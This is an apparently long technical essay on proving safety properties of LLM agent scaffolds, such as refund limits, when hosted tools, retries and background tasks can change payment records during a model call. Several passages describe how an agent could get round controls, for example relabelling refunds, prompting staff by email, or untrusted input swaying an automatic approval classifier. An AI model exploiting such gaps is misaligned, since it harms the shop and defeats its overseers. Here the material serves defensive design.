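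The following scaffold rechecks the total after a successful call, but its author has assumed that a failed call does nothing:

```
if refunded == 0:
    try:
        s := call_model(complaint)
        paid := refunded            // check again after the call
    on error:
        s := standard_letter
        paid := 0                   // wrong if the model has already paid
    if paid == 0:
        refund(100)
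        assert(refunded <= 100)
    send(s)
```

A verifier that havocs the world state only when the call succeeds will wrongly accept this program, because on the error path it still assumes the total is zero, as checked on the first line. The verifier should havoc the world state before the program splits into success and failure, so that the havoc covers both paths. It should havoc `s` only on the success path, since a failed call returns no text. The total may then be 100 when the error handler sets `paid` to zero, so the proof correctly fails.

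A call that ends in an error also returns no record of its tool calls. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, developers can attach their own identifier to each request, and after a timeout the support team can use it to look up whether and when OpenAI received the request. This may help a later investigation, but it doesn't show whether the model issued a refund.

Rereading the total in the error handler is better than assuming zero, but it can still miss a refund in progress. OpenAI's guide to background mode says that closing the connection cancels an ordinary response. That should stop the model from making further tool calls, but it can't recall a request the API has already sent to the payments server, so the handler could read a total of zero just before the refund arrives. It would be safer for the handler to pay nothing and refer the order to staff.

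Some failures do rule out a side effect. SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries*, which documents a client library for several providers, notes that if the library never sent the request, the server never saw it. A proof could leave out the havoc on that path, but only if the scaffold's code can recognise this case. OpenAI's Python library uses the same family of exceptions, `APIConnectionError`, for failures to connect and for timeouts. Code that catches the whole family cannot distinguish a request that was never sent from one that timed out after triggering a refund.

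### One line of code, three requests

The first failure may never reach the scaffold, because the official Python libraries of both OpenAI and Anthropic automatically retry a request up to two times after a connection error, timeout, rate-limit refusal or server error. The line `s := call_model(complaint)` can therefore send three requests. If the model refunds 100 euros during each request and the first two responses get lost, the customer receives 300 euros even though the scaffold receives only one letter.

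Duplicate processing seems to happen. In *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that OpenAI had processed one request twice and generated two complete responses with different identifiers. Another user attributed this to a retry after a timeout. That explanation is consistent with the library's default settings, though OpenAI did not confirm it in the thread.

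Both libraries wait ten minutes by default before a request times out, so a call that times out on every attempt takes about half an hour. Chat developers usually want a faster answer, and both libraries' guides use 20 seconds as an example of a custom timeout. With that setting, a call in which the model spends 21 seconds searching the web and issuing a refund would time out after the refund, and the library would send the request again. Anthropic's *Python SDK* warns that if a non-streaming request takes longer than the timeout, the client closes the connection and retries without having received a response. By default, Anthropic's library also rejects non-streaming requests estimated to take more than about ten minutes, but setting a custom timeout disables this safeguard.

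OpenAI's library does not automatically retry a request once the scaffold has started reading a streamed response, because a replay could duplicate text the scaffold has already received. A replay could just as easily duplicate a refund, and this rule doesn't protect requests without streaming from that.

Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* comes close to stating the return-only abstraction. Google's Python library retries up to four times, and the page describes the basic generation request as generally safe to retry because it "does not modify server-side state". That reason holds for a request that only produces text, but not for one that includes a hosted tool that can write. The same page warns against unconditionally retrying operations that create something new each time.

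### Whether idempotency keys help

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a refund total to 100 is idempotent, but adding 100 to it is not. Payment companies often let clients retry such additions safely by using an idempotency key, a unique value that the client sends with a request and reuses for every retry. Under Jena and Dalal's draft, a server that receives the same key again returns the result of the original request instead of repeating the operation. If the original request is still running, the server returns a conflict error.

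The model providers' client libraries can send an idempotency key. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby library, describes an option that sends the same key with a write request and all its retries. In OpenAI's *feat(client): send X-Stainless-Read-Timeout header* (2025), a change to its Python library, the surrounding code adds a key to requests other than simple reads, but only if someone has configured a header for it. Neither shows what the server does with the key, and Jena and Dalal caution that a client cannot assume a server will respect one unless its support is known in advance. The guides to the two Python libraries describe automatic retries without mentioning idempotency keys. A proof should therefore allow for the possibility that every attempt runs its hosted tools again.

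A provider can offer a suitable guarantee. Sail's *Idempotency* documents keys for Sail's own endpoints, which use OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and says that a retry with the same key returns the existing request instead of starting another generation. Without a new generation, the model can't request another refund.

The payment company's own idempotency keys do not prevent duplicate refunds by themselves. A reply in *Idempotency Issue Causing Duplicate Payment Attempts Through the Square Payments API Integration*, a thread on a payment company's forum, attributes duplicate payments to code that generates a new key for each retry. A retried model call can easily cause the same problem, because the model starts afresh and makes a new tool call. If the payments server creates a key for each tool call, the payment company sees two unrelated refunds.

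A shop that runs its own payments server could derive the key from the order number instead. Both attempts to refund order 5512 would then have the same key, and the payment company would pay only once. If the model chose a different amount the second time, the draft calls for an error, which would also prevent a second payment. The scaffold's own refund could use this key too. The protection lasts only until the key expires, and under the draft the expiry time can differ from server to server.

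### Placing the havoc when the library retries

An exact model of retries havocs the world state at each attempt, inside the library's loop. With the full world-havoc abstraction, one havoc is enough, because a single arbitrary change can produce anything that three in a row could. Retries can cause problems when the proof relies on a narrower assumption about what each request changes. If one request can refund at most 100 euros, a refund total that starts at zero may reach 300 after three attempts. But an assumption that the total never falls still holds after any number of attempts.

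The assumption about the tool-call record also fails. The response that finally arrives lists only its own refund of 100 euros, although the total has risen by 300. The provider has recorded each request correctly, but the scaffold has only the last record.

In both Python libraries, setting `max_retries` to zero, for the whole client or for one request, makes each call in the code send only one request. The scaffold then has to handle the first failure itself. With retries on, the exception that reaches the scaffold describes only the last attempt. Even a rate-limit error, which normally means the model never started, may follow two earlier attempts that each paid the customer.

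### Work that continues in the background

OpenAI's background mode separates starting a model call from receiving its result. The scaffold sets `background` to true and receives an identifier and a status, such as "queued", while the model works. It then asks for the status every few seconds until the response reaches a final state. If the shop's scaffold does other work in the meantime, the refund can come at an awkward moment:

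| Time | Scaffold | Hosted tool | Refund total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Starts the background response | | 0 |
| 10:01 | Reads the refund total | | 0 |
| 10:02 | | Refunds 100 euros | 100 |
| 10:03 | Refunds 100 euros | | 200 |
| 10:04 | Finds that the response is complete | | 200 |

The proof has to let the world state change between any two of the scaffold's steps from 10:00 to 10:04. A havoc only at 10:00 is not enough, because the check at 10:01 then establishes a total of zero and the proof does not account for the refund at 10:02. A havoc only at 10:04 is too late. If the scaffold only waits between 10:00 and 10:04, a single havoc after the waiting loop is enough, because the scaffold does not read or write the world state before then.

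According to OpenAI, a response in background mode keeps running after the connection is lost, and a scaffold that has saved its identifier can reconnect and fetch the result, including the tool-call record. For projects with zero data retention, OpenAI stores the response for only about ten minutes, so a scaffold that is down for longer may lose the record of a refund. The request that starts the task can also time out. If the library retries it, two tasks may run, and the scaffold would have the identifier of only one.

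Cancelling a response does not reliably stop further changes to the world state. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* describes a request that cancels background responses, but cancelling does not reverse a refund already issued. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Jha (2025) reported cancelling a response within a second and seeing the status "cancelled", then finding it "completed" a few minutes later. This is one user's report from July 2025, and the fault may no longer exist. A careful proof would still keep the havocs after a cancellation, unless the provider guarantees that the model's tools have stopped.

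Batches also do their work after the request that submits them. Anthropic's batch service runs the same tool loop as an ordinary request, with a higher iteration limit, and the scaffold collects the results after processing ends. Google's batch service automatically retries individual items, and Google tells customers not to retry them themselves. If another provider automatically retried items that use a payments connector, a scaffold with `max_retries` set to zero could still pay a customer twice.

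### Changes with no known end

Something the model started can keep changing the world after the response has reached its final state. For example, the model might start a program in a hosted container that checks a website every minute. If the provider lets that program run between requests, and the container has network access and a key for the shop's payment account, the program could issue a refund while the scaffold is doing something unrelated.

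A connector might also let the model schedule a refund for midnight. The call returns at 3 p.m., the scaffold finds a refund total of zero and pays 100 euros, and the scheduled job then pays a second refund at midnight. The tool-call record would show the scheduled job, but the refund total would not include the second refund until the job ran.

The model can cause a refund without a payment tool. It might email the accounts department to say that the customer deserves 100 euros, and an employee might make the payment the next morning. The tool-call record would contain the email, but the provider can't tell from that record or from the mail server what the employee will do. If another company's AI agent reads the email, it may act within seconds.

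No final status tells the scaffold that these effects are over. The proof therefore needs a model of continuing interference, in which other parties may change the world state between any two steps of the scaffold. They resemble the drivers in Tkachuk and Dwyer's environments, which can act on a program at any time. Applied to a scaffold that carefully checks after the call, the model looks like this:

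```
havoc s, refunded          // the model call
if refunded == 0:
    havoc refunded         // others may act
    refund(100)
    havoc refunded         // others may act
    assert(refunded <= 100)
```

With only the first havoc, the verifier accepts the program, because the check ensures that the total is zero when the scaffold pays. With all three, it rejects the program, because the assertion requires `refunded <= 100` and the havoc immediately before it allows any total. Moving the check closer to the payment makes a double refund less likely, but the proof still fails because a refund could occur in the remaining gap.

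The proof needs a havoc only before each step that reads or writes the world state and before each assertion about that state. The check that caps a single payment at 50 euros needs no havoc, because it uses only the scaffold's own variables.

Interference may begin before the scaffold's first model call. If yesterday's run of the same program scheduled a refund for this morning, that refund can affect today's run as early as its first line. A proof for a scaffold that runs every day therefore has to allow for interference from the start, and it can establish little about the refund total unless it also assumes limits on what the other parties may change.

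## What can still be proved once the world state may change during a call?

Under the world-havoc abstraction, a proof can no longer use anything the scaffold learned about the world before the call, such as a customer's address, the status of her order or her refund total. Only the scaffold's own variables keep their values.

Few useful programs can be proved correct this way. To verify more of them, the author must either specify more precisely what the call can change, or alter the scaffold or the payment server so that the proof needs fewer facts. Verification researchers have developed four ways to do this, and each can repair the scaffold that refunds a customer twice.

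### Limiting which records can change

A frame condition reduces the havoc to the locations that the attached tools can write. Suppose the shop removes the payments connector from the request and attaches a tool that saves notes about customers' preferences:

```
procedure call_model(prompt) returns (s);
    modifies notes;
```

The verifier now havocs `s` and `notes` at the call. The original proof still holds because the condition that the refund program needs at that point, `refunded <= 0`, contains neither variable. *Boogie Meets Regions* (Banerjee, Barnett and Naumann, 2008) gives the general principle that a command preserves the value of a formula if it writes to none of the locations that the formula reads.

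The proof applies to the real call only if the call respects its frame. Engel, Roth and colleagues, in *Verification of Modifies Clauses in Dynamic Logic with Non-rigid Functions*, define this to mean that the modifies clause includes every location whose value is different after the program runs. A tool may therefore temporarily change a record outside the clause, provided it restores the old value before the call ends.

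The clause also refers to locations as they were before the call. If it permits changes to "the order at the top of the complaints queue", it means the order that was at the top when the call began. A model that rearranges the queue and then refunds the new top order breaks the clause, even though the refund seems to match the wording.

A frame can be narrower than a whole variable. In the version of Boogie that Banerjee and colleagues use, a modifies clause lists only variables, and all of a program's objects are in a single variable called `Heap`. Every method that changes an object therefore has to list the whole heap. They recover the detail with a postcondition, which says that each field of each existing object keeps its old value unless the method has permission to change it. An author can describe payment records in the same way:

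```
for every order o:
    refunded[o] == old(refunded[o])  or  o == 5512
```

If the payments connector can refund only order 5512, whatever the scaffold had established about the totals of all other orders still holds after the call. The original program can then handle a complaint about order 5513 without issuing a double refund.

### When one record has two names

A wrong frame condition can easily look right. Engel and colleagues describe a Java method that makes three assignments to the fields of two linked objects. A frame condition that lists the three obvious locations is correct if the objects are different. But if the caller passes the same object twice, so that two names refer to it (called aliasing), the first assignment redirects a link that the second assignment follows, and the second then writes to a location that the frame condition omits.

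Aliasing also occurs outside programs. Suppose a shop keeps its refund totals in a spreadsheet on a shared drive, and the model has a file tool that can write only to a folder of letters. If an employee has put a shortcut to the spreadsheet in that folder, the model may be able to edit the totals through the shortcut, even though the frame seems to exclude them.

In a Java program, a verifier can at least consider the case in which two references are equal. For accounts and files on other companies' servers, it has only the names the scaffold's author gave them. The author has to state that two names refer to different records, and the verifier cannot check this.

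The set of writable records can also grow during a call. Leino handles this with dynamic frames, which are sets of locations whose membership can change while the program runs. His usual specification lets a method add only newly created objects to its frame. The caller cannot have relied on anything about those objects before the call, so adding them is safe. On the shared drive, this rule would let the model create new letters, but not move an existing spreadsheet into its folder and edit it there, because the scaffold may already have relied on that spreadsheet.

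If nobody knows what a remote server can write, the only safe frame is the whole world state. Engel and colleagues write `*` for a frame that contains the entire heap, which an author can use without knowing every part of the program. This frame is always correct, and for a model call it is equivalent to the world-havoc abstraction. A smaller frame must be justified by the tools' permissions and the request's settings.

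### Limiting how a record can change

A frame condition doesn't help if the model needs the payments connector, because the refund total is then inside the frame and nothing can be proved about its value after the call. But a connector that only issues refunds can't set the total to an arbitrary value, so the proof's author can keep some facts about the total by describing which changes are possible.

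Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, introduced such descriptions for programs that run in parallel and share variables. He adds a rely-condition to each program's specification. This condition relates the states before and after a change, and every change made by the other programs must satisfy it. In one of his examples, several tasks search an array for the first element that passes a test, and a shared variable `t` holds the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on `t' <= t`, where `t'` is the value after the others have acted. If the others could increase `t`, they could replace the position a task had found with a later one.

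When a specification has no rely-condition, Jones assumes that the shared variables do not change. A return-only proof likewise assumes that the world does not change during a model call.

For a model call, let `R(w, w')` be the relation that allows a change from world `w` to world `w'`. If the rest of the program needs the condition `F`, the condition before the call is:

```
F(s, w')  for every text s and every world w' with R(w, w')
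```

The return-only abstraction is the case where `R` allows only `w' = w`, and the world-havoc abstraction is the case where `R` allows every pair `(w, w')`. A frame condition is also a relation, since it requires every location outside the frame to stay the same. *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring, 2021) treats frames this way.

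A fact is stable under `R` if no change that `R` allows can make it false. Suppose the shop assumes that the refund total never falls, written `refunded' >= refunded`. The fact `refunded >= 0` is then stable, but `refunded <= 100` is not, because the total may rise from 100 to 200. The assumption would help prove that a customer received at least a promised amount, but it cannot prove an upper limit.

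The refund program needs a stronger relation. Suppose the connector's operator and the shop's staff also agree that none of their refunds will take an order's total above 50 euros:

```
refunded <= refunded'  and  refunded' <= max(refunded, 50)
```

The `max` covers orders whose total is already above 50, which these people then have to leave alone.

| Fact about the total | If it never falls | If others also never raise it above 50 |
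|---|---|---|
| `refunded >= 0` | Stable | Stable |
| `refunded > 0` | Stable | Stable |
| `refunded == 0` | Not stable | Not stable |
| `refunded <= 50` | Not stable | Stable |
| `refunded <= 100` | Not stable | Stable |

The scaffold can now pay a smaller refund of its own:

```
if refunded == 0:
    s := call_model(complaint)
    refund(50)                    // needs refunded <= 50
    assert(refunded <= 100)
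    send(s)
```

The check establishes that the total is 0 and therefore at most 50. The weaker fact still holds after the call, so the scaffold's payment raises the total to at most 100. Because both limits are stable, the proof also allows for other refunds just before and just after the scaffold's payment. The drawback is that the scaffold can offer only 50 euros.

Jones requires a rely-condition to be reflexive, meaning that it allows the state to stay the same, and transitive, meaning that two allowed changes in a row also make an allowed change. The relation above meets both requirements. Because it is transitive, it still holds after any number of retries or background refunds. A limit on what each request may add is not transitive, so retries can break it.

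### Who has to keep the promise

Jones pairs each rely-condition with a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes that the program itself may make. Developers prove that each program's guarantee satisfies what the others rely on before they write the parallel programs separately. The shop can do this for its own scaffolds, but for a connector whose code it has never seen, it has to accept the operator's promise.

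An employee can break the assumption by refunding 80 euros during the model call, because the scaffold's 50 euros then take the total to 130. Even "the total never falls" may be false if the payment company cancels a refund that a bank has rejected. Jones's method places no limit on what a program may do after somebody violates its rely-condition.

When the code of all the parallel parts is available, software can find suitable relations. *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain* (2026) presents a method that analyses one thread, records the changes that thread can make, and uses them as the rely-condition for the other thread. The method repeats this until the conditions stop changing. If a fact is not stable, the method weakens it by adding the states that interference can produce. For example, if the refund total never falls, `refunded == 0` becomes `refunded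 >= 0`.

The same work has an example in which a thread updates `x` only when `z` equals 1. A shop could use a similar condition to keep its full refund of 100 euros. Suppose everyone except the scaffold agrees not to refund an order that is on hold, and not to lift the hold. The scaffold puts the order on hold, checks that the refunded total is zero, calls the model, pays the refund and then lifts the hold. The condition "the order is on hold and `refunded == 0`" is stable, although `refunded == 0` alone is not.

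A scaffold sometimes relies on something that the other parties cannot see, such as a private list of orders it has already checked. *The Complexity of Interference* (2026) deals with a similar problem between a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, and the program whose memory it manages. The collector's proof depends on a set of safe memory locations, but the program has no information about which locations are in that set. The proposed rule is to prove that the program behaves properly towards every set of the right kind, which includes the collector's. Similarly, if a payment company never reduces any order's total, it never reduces the total of an order on the scaffold's private list.

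### Checking again before paying

A scaffold can avoid assumptions about the call by discarding what it knew and reading the total again:

```
if refunded == 0:
    s := call_model(complaint)
    if refunded == 0:
        refund(100)
        assert(refunded <= 100)
    send(s)
```

Just before the second check, the proof requires only that if `refunded` equals 0, then `refunded <= 0`. This is true of every number, so it holds whatever the call did to the total, and the verifier accepts the program even under the world-havoc abstraction.

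The proof covers only the scaffold's own payment, not a larger refund that the model has already made. The letter in `s` may also be wrong, because the model wrote it before the second check. It might promise a refund that the scaffold then does not pay.

The scaffold should read the total once and use that value. Suppose it tops up each refund to 100 euros with this line:

```
if refunded < 100: refund(100 - refunded)
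```

If the program contacts the payment company each time `refunded` appears, the total may be 50 in the comparison and 150 in the subtraction, and the program would then try to refund minus 50 euros. Hayes and colleagues show that even `x - x` can differ from zero when another program changes `x` between the two readings. Saving the first reading in a variable prevents this error, but the saved value can still go out of date.

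Reading the total again is sound only if the value returned is current and the total does not change before the payment. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that many services read from replicas, which are extra copies of a database that can lag behind the original. A scaffold that reads from such a copy may get a total of zero after the model has paid.

When others may act before the payment, Hayes and colleagues' rule for an `if` statement lets the chosen branch assume only a stable consequence of the condition. If the refund total can rise but never fall, a total above zero will still be above zero when the scaffold pays, so the scaffold can safely rely on a reading that shows the customer has already received a refund. It can't safely rely on a reading of zero, because she may receive a refund between the reading and the payment.

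Lilienthal and Hong judged by hand that 56 of their 66 agent tasks could have this kind of flaw. When they combined pairs of Slack tools into single operations, the average time between the two steps fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, mainly because the model no longer had to process the first result before continuing. A proof still has to allow for a refund during those 0.07 seconds. Their automatic detector flagged only 25% of the vulnerable reference plans and 14% of the vulnerable plans that their own agent produced.

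The problem also affects agents that use web browsers, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its action. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, a follow-up study found this race in ten open-source browser agents.

*CoAgent* (2026) studies several agents working on shared data. It considers sending an agent a message when the data changes, instead of making the agent read the data again. This could spare the scaffold some unnecessary checks, but the scaffold may pay before the message arrives.

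To close the gap, the server has to perform the check and the payment as one step. Processors have an instruction of this kind called compare-and-swap, which Hayes and colleagues use in their main example. It replaces a variable's value only if the variable still has the value that the program read earlier. A payment server could offer a similar operation:

```
refund_if(refunded == 0, 100)     // the server checks and pays in one step
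```

Another option is to give each record a version number and pay only if the number hasn't changed since the scaffold read the record. Zheng and colleagues explain why this can be too strict. In their example, an agent wants to put a data snapshot into use after reading that it passed validation. An audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe to use. A version check stops the agent in both cases, while a check of the relevant facts when the agent writes stops it only after the failed validation. For refunds, a version check would block the payment if an employee had added a comment to the order, but `refund_if` would still pay.

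This operation prevents the scaffold from paying a customer who has already received something. It doesn't restrict the model's connector, which could issue another refund a second later unless it also uses the same operation.

### Letting the payment server enforce the limit

The shop can protect the total from everyone by making the payment server enforce the property itself:

```
refund(amount):                   // runs on the payment server as one step
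    if refunded + amount <= 100:
        refunded := refunded + amount
        return "paid"
    return "rejected"
```

The proof must show that the total is at most 100 at the start and that every operation that can change it keeps it within that limit. The server's check ensures this for its own refund operation, no matter who calls it or how often. After each model call or other interference, the verifier can havoc `refunded` and then assume `refunded <= 100`.

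With this server, the refund program satisfies its assertion without changes to its code. If the model has already refunded 100 euros, the server rejects the scaffold's refund and the total stays at 100. The same limit applies to a refund that a background task schedules for midnight, or one that an employee makes after reading a misleading email. The proof needs no assumption about what the model writes or which tools it calls.

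The server has to compare and add in a single step. Otherwise, two requests could both find a total of zero and both pay 100 euros. An order refunded 250 euros before the shop introduced the limit would also remain above it, but the refund program excludes such orders by checking at the start that the total is zero.

Jones's search program ends with a similar arrangement. In the finished version, the search tasks no longer change `t` directly. They send proposed values to a separate task, which accepts a value only if it is lower than the current one, so a faulty search task cannot raise `t`. But the guarding task, like a server, enforces only the properties it checks. It doesn't check whether the array element at the proposed position passes the test, so a faulty search task could still submit a wrong position.

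Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, prove properties of programs that call code they know nothing about. In their example, a shop asks a buyer's program to pay into the shop's account, then checks the balance before sending the goods. The buyer's program might try to empty the account instead. The account's code allows withdrawals only by someone who has its key, so the balance cannot fall during the call if the buyer cannot reach the key beforehand and the shop's code never gives it away. They contrast their approach with the rely-guarantee method because they assume nothing about the buyer's code except that it must use the shop's public methods.

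They also show how one careless method can defeat the protection. In a faulty version of the account, the withdrawal method still requires the key, but another method lets anyone replace the key. The buyer's program sets a new key and withdraws 1,000 from the account. The withdrawal method is safe on its own, so a reviewer who checked only that method would miss the problem.

For the refund limit, this means checking every way to change the total. If a payments connector has a tool that raises the limit, the model can use it and then issue a larger refund. If the shop enforces the limit on its own MCP server but employees can pay customers through the payment company's website, those payments bypass the check. Either the payment company must then enforce the limit, or every payment must go through the shop's server.

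A strict limit also blocks payments the shop wants to make. A customer whose parcel never arrived may be owed the full 250 euros, not 100 euros as goodwill. The server could apply the limit only to refunds labelled "goodwill", but if the model chooses the label, it can label a goodwill payment as something else. The server needs evidence that the model cannot write, such as the delivery company's record of the lost parcel.

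### What each method costs

| Method | What the proof can use after the call | What the shop has to trust | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame condition | Every fact about records outside the frame | The list is complete, no record has a second name, and nobody else changes the other records | Every fact about records inside the frame |
| Relation on changes | Every stable fact | Everyone who can write to the record obeys the relation | Facts that an allowed change can make false |
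| Reading again | The new reading | The reading is current, and nobody acts before the payment | Control over what the model has already done |
| Limit on the server | The limit itself | The check is a single step and covers every way to pay | Legitimate payments above the limit |

A frame condition takes the least work when the model doesn't need a tool that can affect the money, because the scaffold's code can stay as it is. Relations are most useful inside one organisation, where the same people can write all the programs and check what each one guarantees. For a model with a payments connector, the server's limit gives the strongest protection, but the shop may not control the server. Reading again takes one more line of code and prevents the most likely double refund, so the shop should probably do it even when the remaining gap prevents a complete proof.

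The methods also work together. With the limit on the server, the scaffold can safely try to top up whatever the model has paid:

```
s := call_model(complaint)
r := refunded
if r < 100:
    result := refund(100 - r)     // the server rejects a total above 100
    if result == "rejected":
        refer_to_staff(order)
```

If the model has refunded 30 euros, the scaffold adds 70. If an employee pays 20 euros just after the scaffold reads the total, the server rejects the 70 because it would bring the total to 120. The customer then has 50 euros, and staff can decide about the rest.

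## Which API settings limit what a hosted tool can change?

A verifier accepts a frame condition for a model call without checking it, so something outside the proof has to make the condition true. Settings in the API request can help. Each setting supports a particular assumption, and most of the settings depend on the provider, the operator of a remote server or the company that issued an access token.

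### Leaving hosted tools out

If a request contains no hosted tools, the proof can assume that the call itself leaves the world state unchanged. A verifier can largely check from the program that the request contains none, because the scaffold writes the request. A shop could send every model call through one function that builds the tool list, and prove that the function adds only client-run tools.

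The assumption fails if tools can come from elsewhere. In Managed Agents, the developer declares MCP servers when creating the agent, and a colleague can later change that configuration without editing the scaffold. Anthropic's current web search also adds a container to the request unless, according to Anthropic, the developer sets the tool's `allowed_callers` field to `["direct"]`. An earlier request may also have left a background task running, and removing the tools from the next request doesn't stop it.

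### Choosing tools from a server

OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting limits the API to importing only the tools the developer names. Anthropic's connector lets a developer turn off all of a server's tools by default and then enable a few. In both cases, the proof can assume the model changes only what the enabled tools can change.

The filter checks only tool names, not their arguments. If `create_refund` is enabled, the model can choose any order and any amount that the server and the token permit. Enabling Stripe's general `stripe_api_write` tool for refunds may allow much more than refunds.

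Anthropic's connector also accepts a list of tools to switch off, which is riskier than a list of tools to enable because the model can use any tool the operator adds later. Misspelling a tool's name also leaves it on, and according to Anthropic, the API returns no error when a setting names a tool that doesn't exist. For example, a developer who disables `delete_all_event` leaves `delete_all_events` switched on. The same mistake in a list of enabled tools would only make a tool unavailable to the model.

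OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` setting also caps the number of calls to built-in tools in one response, and the API ignores any further attempts. A cap of one still allows a refund of 250 euros, and an automatic retry presumably starts a new count. OpenAI describes the cap only for built-in tools, so the shop should test whether it also covers calls to a payments server.

The operator can also change an enabled tool's definition or the code behind it. OpenAI warns that such unexpected updates could lead to malicious behaviour.

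Both providers offer some protection against new definitions. OpenAI's API doesn't fetch the server's tool list again while the `mcp_list_tools` entry remains in the conversation's context. With Anthropic's beta feature for fixing the list, the developer copies the definitions into the request, and the API uses exactly those. The developer also needs to have inspected the right list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists no longer vary between connections. If a server follows this revision, the list a developer sees in a test should match the one the provider receives at the same time.

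No setting in the request controls which code the server runs, so the proof must still assume that the operator is trustworthy. OpenAI recommends connecting to a server run by the company that provides the service, such as Stripe's own server, because a third party's server adds another operator to trust.

### Read-only labels

An MCP server can annotate a tool with `readOnlyHint`, which marks it as read-only, or `destructiveHint`, which marks it as one that may destroy something. According to OpenAI, the API's approval setting can filter on `readOnlyHint`. A developer can therefore skip approval for every tool marked read-only, but the server's operator then decides which tools run without approval.

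The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), tells hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also requires hosts to get a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. A later post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), is more permissive. It suggests that a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one.

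A proof can treat the label only as the operator's promise, and even an honest operator may mislabel a tool. Suppose a tool fetches a complaint and marks it as seen. The operator might label that tool read-only, but if the scaffold takes its work from a list of unseen complaints, the tool has removed one from the list. The approval setting also accepts tool names, which are safer here because a new label on the server can't exempt another tool from approval.

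### Approving each call

By default, OpenAI's API requires approval before it runs a call to an MCP tool. The response contains an `mcp_approval_request` entry with the proposed tool's name and arguments, and the API runs the call only after the scaffold sends an approval in a new request. Each approval covers one call. The API contacts the MCP server earlier to fetch its list of tools, so the proof also needs the assumption that listing them changes nothing.

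The decision can be ordinary code. Suppose the shop removes the scaffold's own payment and lets the model propose refunds, and the order's total is at most 100 euros at the start:

```
s, req := call_model(complaint)       // every refund needs approval
while req != none:
    ok := req.tool == "create_refund"
          and req.order == order
          and req.amount > 0
          and refunded + req.amount <= 100
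    s, req := answer(req, ok)         // an approved refund runs here
assert(refunded <= 100)
```

The proof havocs the text and the arguments, so the model may propose anything. It then assumes that a call without approval changes nothing, and that an approved refund raises the total by at most the amount in its arguments. The loop invariant is `refunded <= 100`, which the check preserves. These assumptions are much narrower than one about the whole model call, because the scaffold already has the arguments of the only refund that can happen next.

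Several details can still break it:

- An employee may issue a refund between the check and the approved call.
- One response might contain two requests for 60 euros each. If the scaffold compares both with the old total, it approves both, so it has to count the first amount before it judges the second.
- The client library may resend an approval after a timeout, so the scaffold should turn off automatic retries for these requests.
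- If an employee decides instead of the code, the proof has to allow for either answer. The shop should keep the check and let the employee refuse refunds that pass it.

The approval setting covers only MCP tools. OpenAI doesn't list it as an option for Code Interpreter or the hosted shell, so a command run in a shell container with network access and a payment key could issue a refund without approval.

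Anthropic's connector for the Messages API has no equivalent. Developers can only turn each tool on or off, or delay loading its description. For developers who want a person to confirm changes, Anthropic recommends switching off the tools that write. The scaffold then has to make those changes itself.

Managed Agents has an approval step. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three policies: `always_allow` runs a call, `always_ask` pauses the session until the developer's application answers, and `auto` lets Anthropic's server decide. Remote MCP tools default to `always_ask`, so a tool that an operator adds later can't run without approval. The built-in tools, including Bash, default to `always_allow`.

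A paused session waits indefinitely, so an employee may approve a refund on Monday that the model proposed on Friday. The application should therefore read the total again just before it sends the approval. Policy changes apply only to new sessions, so a shop that tightens its rules after a bad refund must also deal with the sessions already running.

Under `auto`, the server runs calls it classifies as safe, denies those it classifies as high-risk, and requests approval for the rest. These decisions depend partly on what the user has asked for, and the server counts messages the application posts on the user's behalf as evidence of that. Anthropic warns that untrusted input relayed in such messages can lead the server to allow a call. A customer's demand for 100 euros is untrusted input of this kind. The `auto` policy may prevent many bad refunds, but a proof can't assume that it will prevent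 a particular one, because the outcome depends on a judgement about each call and not on a fixed rule.

### Limiting the credential

An access token has its own list of permissions, which the company that issued it enforces. This list can imply a different frame from the list of tools. OpenAI's connectors show the difference:

| Connector | What its tools do | Permission for the tools that read content | Frame from the tools | Frame from the permission |
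|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read messages | `gmail.modify` | Empty | The mailbox |
| Google Calendar | Search and read events | `calendar.events` | Empty | Calendar events |
| Google Drive | Search and download files | `drive.readonly` | Empty | Empty |
| Outlook Mail | List, search and fetch messages | `Mail.Read` | Empty | Empty |

Suppose the shop wants to prove that a model call with the Gmail connector never changes an email. A proof based on the list of tools succeeds because every tool only reads. A proof based on the credential fails because Google would accept a change made with the token. Both results are correct under their assumptions. The first assumes that OpenAI keeps its Gmail tools read-only and uses the token for nothing else, while the second assumes only that Google enforces the token's permissions.

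For Outlook, both frames are empty. Even if OpenAI's connector tried to delete a message by mistake, Microsoft should refuse the request because the credential doesn't permit deletion. A property proved from the credential's frame therefore still holds when the tools change, even if the operator never announces the change.

A token with narrow permissions can also limit a server with powerful tools. If the calendar server offers `delete_all_events` but the token only permits reading, the deletion should fail. OpenAI doesn't store the token, so the scaffold has to send it with every request. The scaffold can therefore easily use a read-only token while the model drafts letters, and one with write access only when the model needs to make a change.

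We can't assume that the caller's token limits what a server can change if the server has its own credentials. A payments server might use the token only to identify the shop, then make refunds with a secret key that permits much more. Permissions can also be too broad for the frame that a proof needs. `calendar.events` covers events in general, so it can't limit the model to one meeting.

### Domain filters

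Anthropic's web tools accept either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones. With an allowed list, we can assume in the proof that the tool opens pages only on those sites. This helps if an email from a stranger might otherwise lead the model to open a link that changes something as soon as it is opened.

An entry for `example.com` in a domain list also covers all of its subdomains. For web search, an entry can include a path, such as `example.com/blog`. But according to Anthropic, an entry with a path never matches a page in the fetch tool. If a developer tries to block `example.com/unsubscribe`, the fetch tool can still open the unsubscribe link.

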